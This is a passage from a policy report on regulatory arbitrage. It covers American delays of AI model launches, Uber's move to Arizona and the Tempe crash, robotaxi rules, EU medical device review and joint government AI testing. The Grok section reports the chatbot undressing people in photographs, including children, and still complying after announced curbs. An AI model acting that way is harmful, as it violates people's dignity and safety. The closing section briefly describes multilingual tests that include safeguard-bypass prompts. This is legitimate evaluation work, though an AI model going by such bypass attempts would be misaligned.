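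The order also affected GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public on 26 June. OpenAI instead released it that day to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the change, according to the Center for American Progress. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners and that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, cites both episodes as proof that the voluntary framework was really a system of compulsory approval.

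Under GovAI's method, GPT-5.6 would have a delay of zero if it reached Americans and Europeans at the same time in July. European customers would still have waited at least 12 days because of a request by the American government. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

### Did anyone launch abroad first?

In June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to these delays by releasing its next model in Britain or France before the United States, as device makers might have done. Anthropic restored Mythos to American organisations before foreign ones, and OpenAI's first partners for GPT-5.6 were American companies, according to FAI. It is unclear whether another developer has since launched abroad first to avoid American testing, but an American company would gain little by doing so.

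American measures give AI developers less reason than medical device makers to launch abroad first. The FDA controls which devices a company may sell to Americans, and American law lets manufacturers export many unapproved devices to Europe. Export controls, by contrast, restrict what foreigners may receive from an American company, so the June order would have prohibited a launch in London. The voluntary framework doesn't reward going abroad either, because its 30 days come before a developer shares the model with any other partner, in any country. To escape these measures, a company would have to move its staff and computers out of the United States, and sending the model's weights abroad could itself count as an export.

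The American measures may instead lead customers to choose developers from other countries. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors win foreign markets. A company in Jakarta that lost Fable overnight in June might well want a second supplier whose model the US government can't switch off. The company would then be using AI from a developer under different rules, even though no developer had changed where it launched.

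The American government also limited who could test the models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The administration wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

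The institute could still test the models once they were on sale, but by then the public would already have been exposed to any serious flaw. It is also uncertain whether the reversal will last. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished framework restricts sharing models with other governments.

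## Cases in which AI deployment moved or was limited by place

Self-driving cars are a better test of whether companies avoid safety review than language models, which launched late in Europe more because of privacy law than safety review. A self-driving car can kill someone as soon as it is on the road, and US states have different rules about what a company must do before putting one there. In December 2016, Uber moved its test cars from California, which required a permit, to Arizona, which did not, and in March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian there.

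### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco on 14 December 2016, with employees on board to take over if necessary. Within hours, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected that the cars needed the same test permit as 20 other companies' cars, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016). Uber replied that the rule did not apply because its cars could not drive continuously without a person watching. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona. Arizona required no special permit, according to Somerville and Sage's *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (2016).

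Uber's move from San Francisco to Arizona is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. The California permit that Uber refused to get for its self-driving cars cost $150, and the DMV offered to help Uber get one quickly, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). But the permit also required a company to report crashes and to publish how often a person had to take back control of its cars. Uber said it refused on principle. The reports would also have shown competitors and the public how immature its system was.

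Arizona competed for Uber's business. Governor Doug Ducey was promoting the state on social media before Uber announced its move from California, according to *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016). He welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads" and complained about California's bureaucracy in a statement quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*.

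Uber soon returned to California. In March 2017 it obtained the permit after all, for two cars. Arizona became a much larger base, and a year later Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in automated mode hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, explained the causes of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

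The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, and not to brake hard if that could lessen a crash but not prevent it. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

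The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked at it 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause and traced it to the way Uber ran its tests. Each car had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber combined their jobs so it could run more cars. The test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB listed two further contributing factors: the pedestrian, who was probably impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

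How much Uber's move contributed to the crash depends on what would have happened in California. Without the move, that car would probably not have been on that road. But a similar crash could have happened in San Francisco, because California's permit did not address most of these faults. For tests with a person on board, the state required trained operators who actively monitored the car, earlier testing in controlled conditions, and crash reports. Uber met such conditions on paper, since it trained its operators for at least three weeks and banned phones, and California gave it a permit in 2017. The conditions the NTSB lists do not include a second operator or automatic emergency braking.

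Pennsylvania's guidance comes closer to addressing what went wrong in Tempe. To get the state's permit to test above 25 miles an hour, a company must put a second person in the front seat or give a single operator extra training. But applying for the permit is voluntary, and Pennsylvania published the guidance four months after the crash, partly in response to it. Before the crash, Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh, where the state had no guidance.

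Uber's move to Arizona explains where the death happened better than why it happened. Arizona didn't require anyone to review Uber's safety plan, so nobody there noticed that Uber didn't have one. A reviewer who asked how Uber kept its operators attentive might have prevented the crash, but this kind of review was still new when the NTSB recommended it. The NTSB also noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether any state's rules made testing safer.

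Uber lost much more from the crash than it would have from getting a permit. It stopped testing on public roads everywhere for nine months, then restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour with two people in each car. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian in time and avoided the crash. Uber had exposed the people of Tempe to a fault that it could fix within six months.

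Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change the rules for other companies. An order he had signed on 1 March 2018 required developers of cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met federal standards and could stop safely after a failure. The state had no process for checking these declarations, and developers with a person in the car did not have to declare anything. In November 2019 the NTSB found that other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had, and criticised the state's inaction. In 2021 Arizona passed a law with much the same conditions.

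### Driverless taxis in Texas and California

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Tesla have since carried passengers in states with very different rules. California requires separate DMV permits for testing with a person in the car, testing without one, and deployment. Companies also need authorisation from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. In 2017, Texas let driverless cars onto its roads without a permit and barred cities from regulating them.

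| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Rules until May 2026 | No permit; insurance, registration, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic law | Permits from two agencies, in stages |
| Rules in late 2026 | State authorisation for commercial services, based largely on the company's own declarations | Permits from two agencies, in stages |
| Waymo | Driverless service in Austin since March 2025 | Paid driverless service in San Francisco since August 2023 |
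| Tesla | Service in Austin since June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat | Service in the San Francisco Bay Area since July 2025, launched with a human driver |

Tesla launched in Austin and then in California about six weeks later, using similar technology. The employee in the car sat in the passenger seat in Austin and behind the wheel in California. This difference closely matches the rules, since Tesla had no California permit for driverless cars in 2025 and had not applied for one. It is less certain that the rules led Tesla to choose Austin first, because the company has its headquarters and a large factory there.

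Waymo's first market also had light rules. It opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. California's review accounts for only some of that gap. Waymo received the state's permit for driverless testing in October 2018 but had not begun using it by the time of the NTSB report a year later. Phoenix's wide, dry suburban streets are also an easier place to start than San Francisco.

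Waymo's next launches are the best evidence that developers don't generally avoid places with strict rules. It opened in San Francisco 19 months before it opened in Austin, although Texas would have let it start without a permit. By November 2025, about two-thirds of its roughly 2,500 cars were in California. The state had slowed Waymo down, but it also had dense cities full of people who pay for taxis, and the burden of getting permits didn't outweigh that advantage. The launch calculation predicts this result for a large market with strict rules.

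Permits did not prevent serious accidents in California. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. It resumed testing in 2024 with people at the wheel, in Phoenix and Dallas before California.

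Texas's rules have since moved some way towards California's. Companies that carry passengers or goods in automated vehicles now need an authorisation, according to the state motor vehicle department's announcement, *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (TxDMV, 2026). FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists requirements including a recording device, compliance with traffic law and a way to stop safely if the system fails. Companies certify much of this themselves. On 28 May 2026, the day enforcement began, Tesla certified its own software as Level 4, meaning it needs no human supervision under set conditions, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026).

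The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) can suspend or revoke an authorisation, a power that Arizona's governor had to improvise in 2018. It also takes complaints from the public, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), but The Dallas Express reports that it is unlikely to act on one unless the car's behaviour could cause death or serious injury. Texas is still the easier state to enter. Neither Waymo nor Tesla left when the state tightened its rules, but the new rules require so little that this is weak evidence of how companies would respond to stricter ones.

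Even under this light requirement, Tesla had to register its fleet, and the public learned that it had 42 robotaxis in Texas, compared with 577 vehicles for Waymo, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

### Can crash data compare the two states?

Crash data from Texas and California allow only a partial test of whether lighter rules expose people to more danger. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies in every state to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but not how far their cars drove, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, so its rates can be calculated. But if its rate were higher in Austin than in San Francisco, the cause could be faster roads rather than weaker rules.

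Tesla's figures are harder still to compare. Its cars that drive themselves in Austin fall under the reporting rules for automated driving, while its cars with human drivers in California fall under the rules for driver assistance, which cover only more serious crashes. A minor crash could therefore enter the federal data if it happened in Austin but not if it happened in California. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page links to the city's own record of incidents, but no equivalent record covers all of California.

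Deaths would be easier to compare, but the fleets are too small. If each of Tesla's 42 Texas cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 1.5 million miles a year. At the recent American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected rate would be one death every 54 years, or one every four years for Waymo's 577 cars. A single crash like the one in Tempe therefore provides a great deal of evidence about how a company worked but almost none about the death rate under a state's rules.

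### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and several other governments threatened action or opened investigations. On 14 January 2026, X announced restrictions that, according to some reports, applied only where such images were illegal.

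In the statement quoted by DW, X said it had stopped all users everywhere from using the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from *generating* images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in jurisdictions where that was illegal.

Neither worked fully at first. The next day, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California could still produce images of people in bikinis. Nine Reuters journalists then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*). In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of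 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*.

The announcement shows how one company can follow strict rules everywhere for one function and country by country for another. A restriction by country depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture is, so someone in a country without a relevant law could still generate an image of a woman in London and post it where people in London would see it.

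X was also able to launch the feature in Europe without a safety assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but X published three annual reports that did not mention Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that the law required X to include it. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026) and had not decided the case by early December. The British regulator, Ofcom, began considering its own decision in October, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026).

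Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

### OpenAI's threat to leave the EU

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might class ChatGPT and the model behind it, GPT-4, as high-risk systems, and he expected lawmakers to soften it. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, called this kind of argument blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

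The remark was conditional from the start, and newspapers reported it as more of a threat than it was. OpenAI then expanded in the EU, announcing its first office there, in Dublin, that September. In 2025 it said it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose models.

Altman might still have got some of what he wanted, since the final Act did not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default. But OpenAI had been lobbying for this since 2022, and the French and German governments also pressed for lighter treatment of these models, so his remark alone can't explain the result. He made it while the text could still change, when a threat to leave was most useful and actually leaving would have been premature.

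### How often companies move

When Uber took its cars to Arizona, 20 other companies had the California permit it had refused to apply for, so about one in 21 left. Most such stories lack a comparable figure. By January 2019 California had approved 62 permits for testing with a person in the car, and none of those approvals drew as much attention as Uber's move. The press likewise covered Meta's decision to withhold some of its AI models from Europe, but not the hundreds of releases that reached Europe on time.

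News reports can also miss regulatory arbitrage. If a start-up reads California's rules and opens its first office in Dallas instead, there is no revoked registration or departing fleet to report. Such a company had many states to choose from, since 21 had no rules on testing automated vehicles in June 2019. These cases show that companies do move to avoid safety rules, that governments invite them to, and that a company can limit a feature to the places where it is legal. They don't show what share of companies behave this way.

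Public registers could give a better answer. Texas now publicly lists the autonomous vehicle fleets it has authorised, and California lists its permit holders. Researchers could count the companies that operate in Texas but never applied in California, and check whether that number changes when either state changes its rules.

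## How device regulators have shared reviews across borders

When countries share reviews, a company gains less by choosing a lenient market, but it may gain by choosing a lenient reviewer. Every EU member state accepted a medical device certificate from any of the reviewers, called notified bodies, so a device maker could avoid a strict one and still sell in the same countries. Uber, by contrast, had to move its cars to another state to avoid California's permit requirement.

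Device regulators have shared their work in four main ways. They differ in how much of the decision each country gives up.

| Form | What countries share | Who decides on a device | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Test methods and technical requirements | Each regulator | Standards arrive late or leave out the hardest questions |
| Shared audits | A report on the manufacturer's factory and procedures | Each regulator | Every country misses what one auditor misses |
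| Reliance | Another regulator's review, as evidence | The relying regulator | It copies a mistake it could not see |
| Mutual recognition | The certificate itself | The first reviewer, for everyone | Manufacturers seek out the weakest reviewer |

### One certificate for the whole of Europe

Europe chose mutual recognition to create a single market. *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices* (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, 2025) traces the idea to a 1979 ruling of the European Court of Justice that a product lawfully sold in one member state could normally be sold in the others. In 1985 the member states applied the idea to certificates for industrial goods. Several of the first notified bodies for devices had grown out of industrial inspection. The German TÜV organisations began by checking steam boilers, and DEKRA by checking heavy lorries.

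When officials drafted the first European device laws in the late 1980s, some suggested copying the system for medicines, and a German representative wanted clinical trials to show that devices were effective. The drafters rejected this because they thought a new agency would cost too much and Europe had too few device experts to staff one.

By 2012 a manufacturer could choose among more than 70 notified bodies to review a device. Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, complained in Hansard's *Wednesday 6th March 2013* (2013) that if one body refused a device and another approved it, the refusal stayed confidential. His committee had investigated "forum shopping", in which manufacturers look for the least stringent reviewer. It wanted a public record of every time a manufacturer approached a notified body, according to UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical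 implants* (2012). The committee heard no criticism of the six British bodies, and Miller admitted that nobody knew how widespread forum shopping was.

### The fake hip

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested European device regulation with a fictitious hip implant. Reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and took the design to 14 notified bodies in five countries. The all-metal design was modelled on a hip that its maker had recalled worldwide, and its file stated that the implant released potentially toxic amounts of metal into the body (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012).

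According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip implant design provisional approval, and one varied its fee depending on whether the product passed. Quotes for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few of the bodies would have insisted on a clinical study, although hip implants were in the highest risk class. An official at the Czech body told the reporters it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients", and later said it had followed the law. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed.

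The search for a certificate also included a sales presentation in Seoul by a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body (Cohen, 2012, *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*). One of the firm's employees told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

No notified body issued a final certificate for the hip. Hungary's health authority found that the Hungarian bodies had known about the risks and made no offer because they had too little data on the device, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*. A full review elsewhere might also have stopped the implant. The reporters' investigation is therefore good evidence of how some bodies sought customers, but it is not evidence of how many dangerous devices they certified. The reporters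 approached about a fifth of Europe's notified bodies and did not choose them at random.

### How free choice lowers standards

All of these bodies applied the same law, but it left much to their judgement. It required clinical data for implants but set no minimum amount, and the data could come from a similar device. A strict reviewer might demand a trial when a lenient one would accept a few published articles.

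Honest mistakes alone could let unsafe devices through. Suppose that every notified body wrongly passes 5% of unsafe devices and that their mistakes are independent. A manufacturer that keeps applying until it succeeds then has a 23% chance of getting an unsafe device approved within five applications, and a 40% chance within ten. If refusals are secret, the tenth body doesn't know that nine others refused the device. If a company applied again to the FDA, the agency would have its earlier file.

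The bodies also depended on manufacturers for their income. A strict body lost clients to a lenient one, and the patients who would have benefited from strictness had no say in which body a manufacturer chose. Fraser and colleagues point out that a body may hesitate to withdraw a certificate even on safety grounds, because the manufacturer could take its other products to a competitor.

Competition among reviewers also has advantages. A manufacturer may pick a review body for its speed or its expertise in heart valves, and a single agency has less reason to develop either. But outsiders could not tell whether a body passed many devices because it attracted good manufacturers or because its reviews were lenient.

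### What the EU changed

The EU began to tighten supervision of notified bodies before it replaced the law, mainly because of the Poly Implant Prothèse scandal. The company's use of industrial silicone in breast implants went undetected until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and the notified body always announced its visits, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions*.

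Before January 2013, each EU member state supervised its own notified bodies. From then on, teams that included experts from the Commission and other countries joined the inspections. These teams carried out 25 voluntary assessments in 23 countries by November 2014, and a regulation made such assessments mandatory from late 2013, according to the European Commission's *PIP Action Plan*. Some bodies could not show that their reviewers were qualified for the work, according to Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments*. One of the first five mandatory assessments ended in a negative decision, according to FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices*.

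When notified bodies reapplied under the MDR, a joint team assessed each application. Bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must tell any new body about earlier refusals. These two requirements prevent the repeated secret attempts in the example above. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

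By October 2025, 51 bodies could certify devices under the MDR. Six of them had not been notified bodies under the old rules, so at most 45 of the more than 70 bodies that existed in 2012 had returned. Stricter requirements probably kept some out, but the bodies based in Britain also lost their EU status through Brexit, and others merged or gave up device work.

The remaining notified bodies may still judge devices differently. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation concludes that supervision still varies between countries, and no central authority directly oversees the bodies. More manufacturers disagreed than agreed that the bodies had become more consistent under the new rules. Figures on refusals do not settle the question. Of 1,149 refused applications, 55% were for devices the body was not authorised to assess, 16% were incomplete, and 13% put the product in the wrong category, so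 only the remaining 17% or so could have involved doubts about the device itself.

Fraser and colleagues blame the inconsistency on the system's structure, in which different organisations approve clinical studies, certify devices and monitor their safety. A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain it. Fraser and colleagues report that 35 notified bodies together employed 5,267 people in 2023, compared with 2,230 at the FDA's device centre. But the Commission unit that coordinates the system had 23 staff in early 2025, including administrative support.

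### Common standards and the regulators' forum

Common standards require the least trust, because each country can check the results itself. If regulators agree on how to test a pacemaker's battery, a manufacturer can run the test once and send the results to all of them. International organisations write most of these standards, and much of the expertise comes from industry. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the part of the law that the standard covers.

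Writing and updating standards takes years. Europe had about 220 recognised device standards under its old laws, but the MDR required officials to approve them all again, and only about 20 had passed by January 2025, according to Fraser and colleagues. The Commission counted 38 that October, including those for diagnostic tests. It recognised more in 2026 but gave manufacturers five years to adapt, according to RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*.

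Regulators have had the most success with ISO 13485, a standard for how manufacturers control design, production and complaints. The FDA kept its own rules for decades, but its regulation has incorporated the standard since February 2026. A company can now run its factory under largely the same rules for Europe and America. European and American regulators may still require different clinical evidence, because no general standard sets how many patients a trial of a new implant needs.

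Regulators do much of this work through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which they founded in 2011 to replace an earlier task force that included industry. Its members include the United States, the EU, Japan, China, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Britain. The forum writes common definitions, forms and guidance, which aren't binding until a member adopts them. In 2013, for example, it agreed on a definition of software that is itself a medical device, and regulators including the FDA now use it. There is no comparable evidence that the forum has made devices safer.

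Members can also exchange confidential warnings about dangerous devices, but membership does not ensure that they do. Australia's joint registry revealed problems with one all-metal hip in 2007, and the hip left the Australian market in 2009. According to the government's account in Hansard, the British regulator did not learn of the concerns until April 2010, because its Australian counterpart had not passed on the data. The worldwide recall followed that August. The forum's predecessor already ran an exchange for such warnings at the time, but surgeons in Britain kept implanting the hip for up to three years after the first signs of trouble.

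### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement with annexes for several industries, including medical devices. Under the device annex, European bodies would inspect factories for the FDA and evaluate some products against American law, while American bodies would do the same for the EU under European law. A manufacturer in Munich could then have had its American review done in Germany.

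The annex provided only limited recognition. A European certificate would not have been enough to sell a device in the United States, because the European body had to apply American rules and the FDA kept the final decision. Product evaluations covered only selected low- and moderate-risk devices. The annex excluded reviews of high-risk devices, which caused the three-year lag, so it could have done little about the staggered launches that most concerned patients and companies.

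The annex began with a three-year transition period, in which the two sides were to train each other's reviewers, inspect factories together and compare reports. It never came into routine use. The FDA had to check that each European body could apply American law, which took time and staff. The European bodies had to invest in training without knowing how many customers they would get, and manufacturers gained little because they still had to meet two sets of rules.

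The annex on medicines also stalled, but the two sides revived it in 2017 for a narrower purpose. Each agreed to accept the other's inspections of drug factories once it had assessed the inspectors. The FDA assessed the authorities of the EU countries one by one and had recognised all 28 by July 2019. Both sides could then stop repeating many routine inspections, but they still decided separately which drugs to approve. Recognition worked here because the inspectors were public authorities looking for much the same things and each side had checked the other's work first.

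Political disputes can end mutual recognition of device reviews even when the reviewers are good. The EU and Switzerland accepted each other's device certificates until May 2021, when the EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect. The EU declined to update the agreement because of a wider dispute over its treaties with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers immediately needed a representative inside the EU and new labels, although their devices and factories had not changed.

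### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) involves less sharing than the 1998 agreement was meant to, but it has achieved more. Its full members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. They tested it from 2014 and began regular operation in 2017. The EU and Britain take part as observers.

A manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the member regulators have jointly recognised. The auditor checks the company against ISO 13485 and the additional rules of each country where it sells. The audit covers management, purchasing, design, production, complaint handling, injury reporting and product registration. The auditor follows a fixed sequence of tasks and grades each fault on a common scale. Each three-year cycle starts with a full audit, followed by shorter ones in the later years.

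Regulators that share an MDSAP audit still decide separately whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell, and what to do with the audit report. Canada has required an MDSAP certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019. The FDA accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections but can send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem.

Auditors, like notified bodies, depend on manufacturers for their fees. The member regulators try to counter this by watching auditors at work and reviewing their reports. An auditor that finds a very serious fault must tell them within five working days. A lenient auditor therefore risks losing its recognition in five countries. But if an auditor misses a fraud, all five regulators may miss it too, which was less likely when each sent its own inspector.

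According to the Commission's evaluation, thirteen European notified bodies also work as MDSAP auditors. They had issued more than 1,600 European certificates after audits that served both systems, roughly one in seven of the certificates that notified bodies had issued under the new European rules by October 2024. These companies had one audit visit where they might have had two. The programme's proven benefit is therefore less duplication. Its effect on safety is unproven, since nobody appears to have shown whether companies with a shared audit have fewer recalls.

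The EU may soon make more use of audits from the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). Amendments to the Medical Device Regulation that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would let the EU rely on assessments from trusted foreign systems such as MDSAP, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Manufacturers would still have to meet all European requirements.

### Britain's plan to rely on foreign approvals

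Under reliance, a regulator reads another regulator's review and then makes its own decision. This suits countries too small to attract many applications or without enough experts to examine every device. Many countries outside the EU already accept the CE mark as evidence, though the Commission notes that delays under the MDR have led some to accept other approvals as well.

Britain has planned to rely on foreign device reviews more than most large countries do. After Brexit the government meant to replace the CE mark with a British one, but it repeatedly postponed the change for fear of shortages. Rules made in 2023 let CE-marked devices onto the market in Great Britain until mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the device and the European law it meets. In July 2025 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), confirmed that it would create a route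 for devices approved in Australia, Canada or the United States. It also announced a further consultation on accepting the CE mark indefinitely. The new route depended on further legislation, so there are no results yet to show whether it brings devices to British patients sooner.

Under the plan, Britain's safety standards would depend partly on decisions made elsewhere. If the EU adopts its proposal to accept less clinical data before certifying breakthrough devices, devices certified on that basis could reach British hospitals without any change in British law. An American approval may rest on a large randomised trial, or it may be a 510(k) clearance with no trial, so the MHRA has to consider what kind of review a device received as well as which country approved it.

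Reliance also tends to preserve the order of launch. A company must first get approval elsewhere, so the relying country comes second by design, as Australia usually did in Rowe and colleagues' comparison of AI devices. Coming second can be an advantage, but only if someone records early faults and passes them on to the relying regulator.

### The missing European register

For most of the period when devices reached Europe first, nobody outside government could compile a list of them. The EU had a database, Eudamed 2, but it held limited information and was closed to doctors and the public. Some countries built their own registers, but these were incompatible. As a result, Hwang and colleagues had to search press releases for European approvals, and Davis and colleagues could estimate the number of recalls but not the recall rate.

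Of the 139 studies in the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 90 used FDA data, and only nine examined approval in the EU. Researchers studied the American system more partly because it published its records, so its faults are much better known than those of the European system.

Members of the European Parliament were already asking for a single database in 2012, Cohen reported in *The lack of implant regulation in Europe is finally starting to bite*. The MDR provided for one, called EUDAMED, with six parts. After years of delay, four of the parts became mandatory on 28 May 2026. They cover companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and national authorities' checks on products already on sale.

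EUDAMED's records are still incomplete. Manufacturers had until 28 November 2026 to register devices that were already on the market, and certificates issued before the start date do not have to be entered until 28 May 2027, according to *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, guidance from the Irish regulator, HPRA. Notified bodies must also enter the certificates they refuse or withdraw, and the public can see this information. These entries provide much of the record of refusals that British MPs wanted in 2012.

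The part of Eudamed for serious incidents and corrective actions, including recalls, is not yet mandatory. BSI, a large notified body, expected the Commission to declare it ready in the third quarter of 2026, and BIVDA, a British trade association for makers of diagnostic tests, expected mandatory use to begin in early 2027. The part for clinical studies was still in development. Even when the incident records open, the public will see only some of them. The notified bodies' trade group has asked for better access for its members, according to RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed*.

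EUDAMED will also never include many of the devices that failed and left the market before 28 May 2026. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, manufacturers need not register a device if they had no units left to sell by that date, unless a safety problem with it comes up later. A researcher who used the database to judge the old European system would therefore see mainly the products that stayed on the market, and would overestimate how safe the system's devices had been.

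## Coordinating model evaluation across countries

Device regulators found it easier to share factory audits than decisions about which devices were safe enough to sell. Governments that evaluate AI models have so far shared even less. Their experts compare test methods, but no government appears to have agreed to accept another's evaluation in place of its own.

### What exists in late 2026

| Arrangement | What it involves | Is it binding? |
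|---|---|---|
| International network of government AI institutes | Members develop and compare test methods | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models evaluate them and report serious incidents | The Act is; the code is voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies set up internal controls and hire outside auditors | No |
| Illinois audit law | Large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Yes |
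| Manchester Compact | Four principles that Britain wants the G20 to adopt | No; governments have not agreed on it |

The two binding laws apply to developers. Neither obliges a government to accept, or even read, another government's evaluation.

Governments already run tests together through a network they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's testing body, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

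In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They recorded settings such as the maximum length of an answer, to discuss how differences in method changed the results. They also used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how such tools might work together, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

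The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The testers gave two openly published models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both an AI model and people graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human graders. The testers concluded that translations had to suit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

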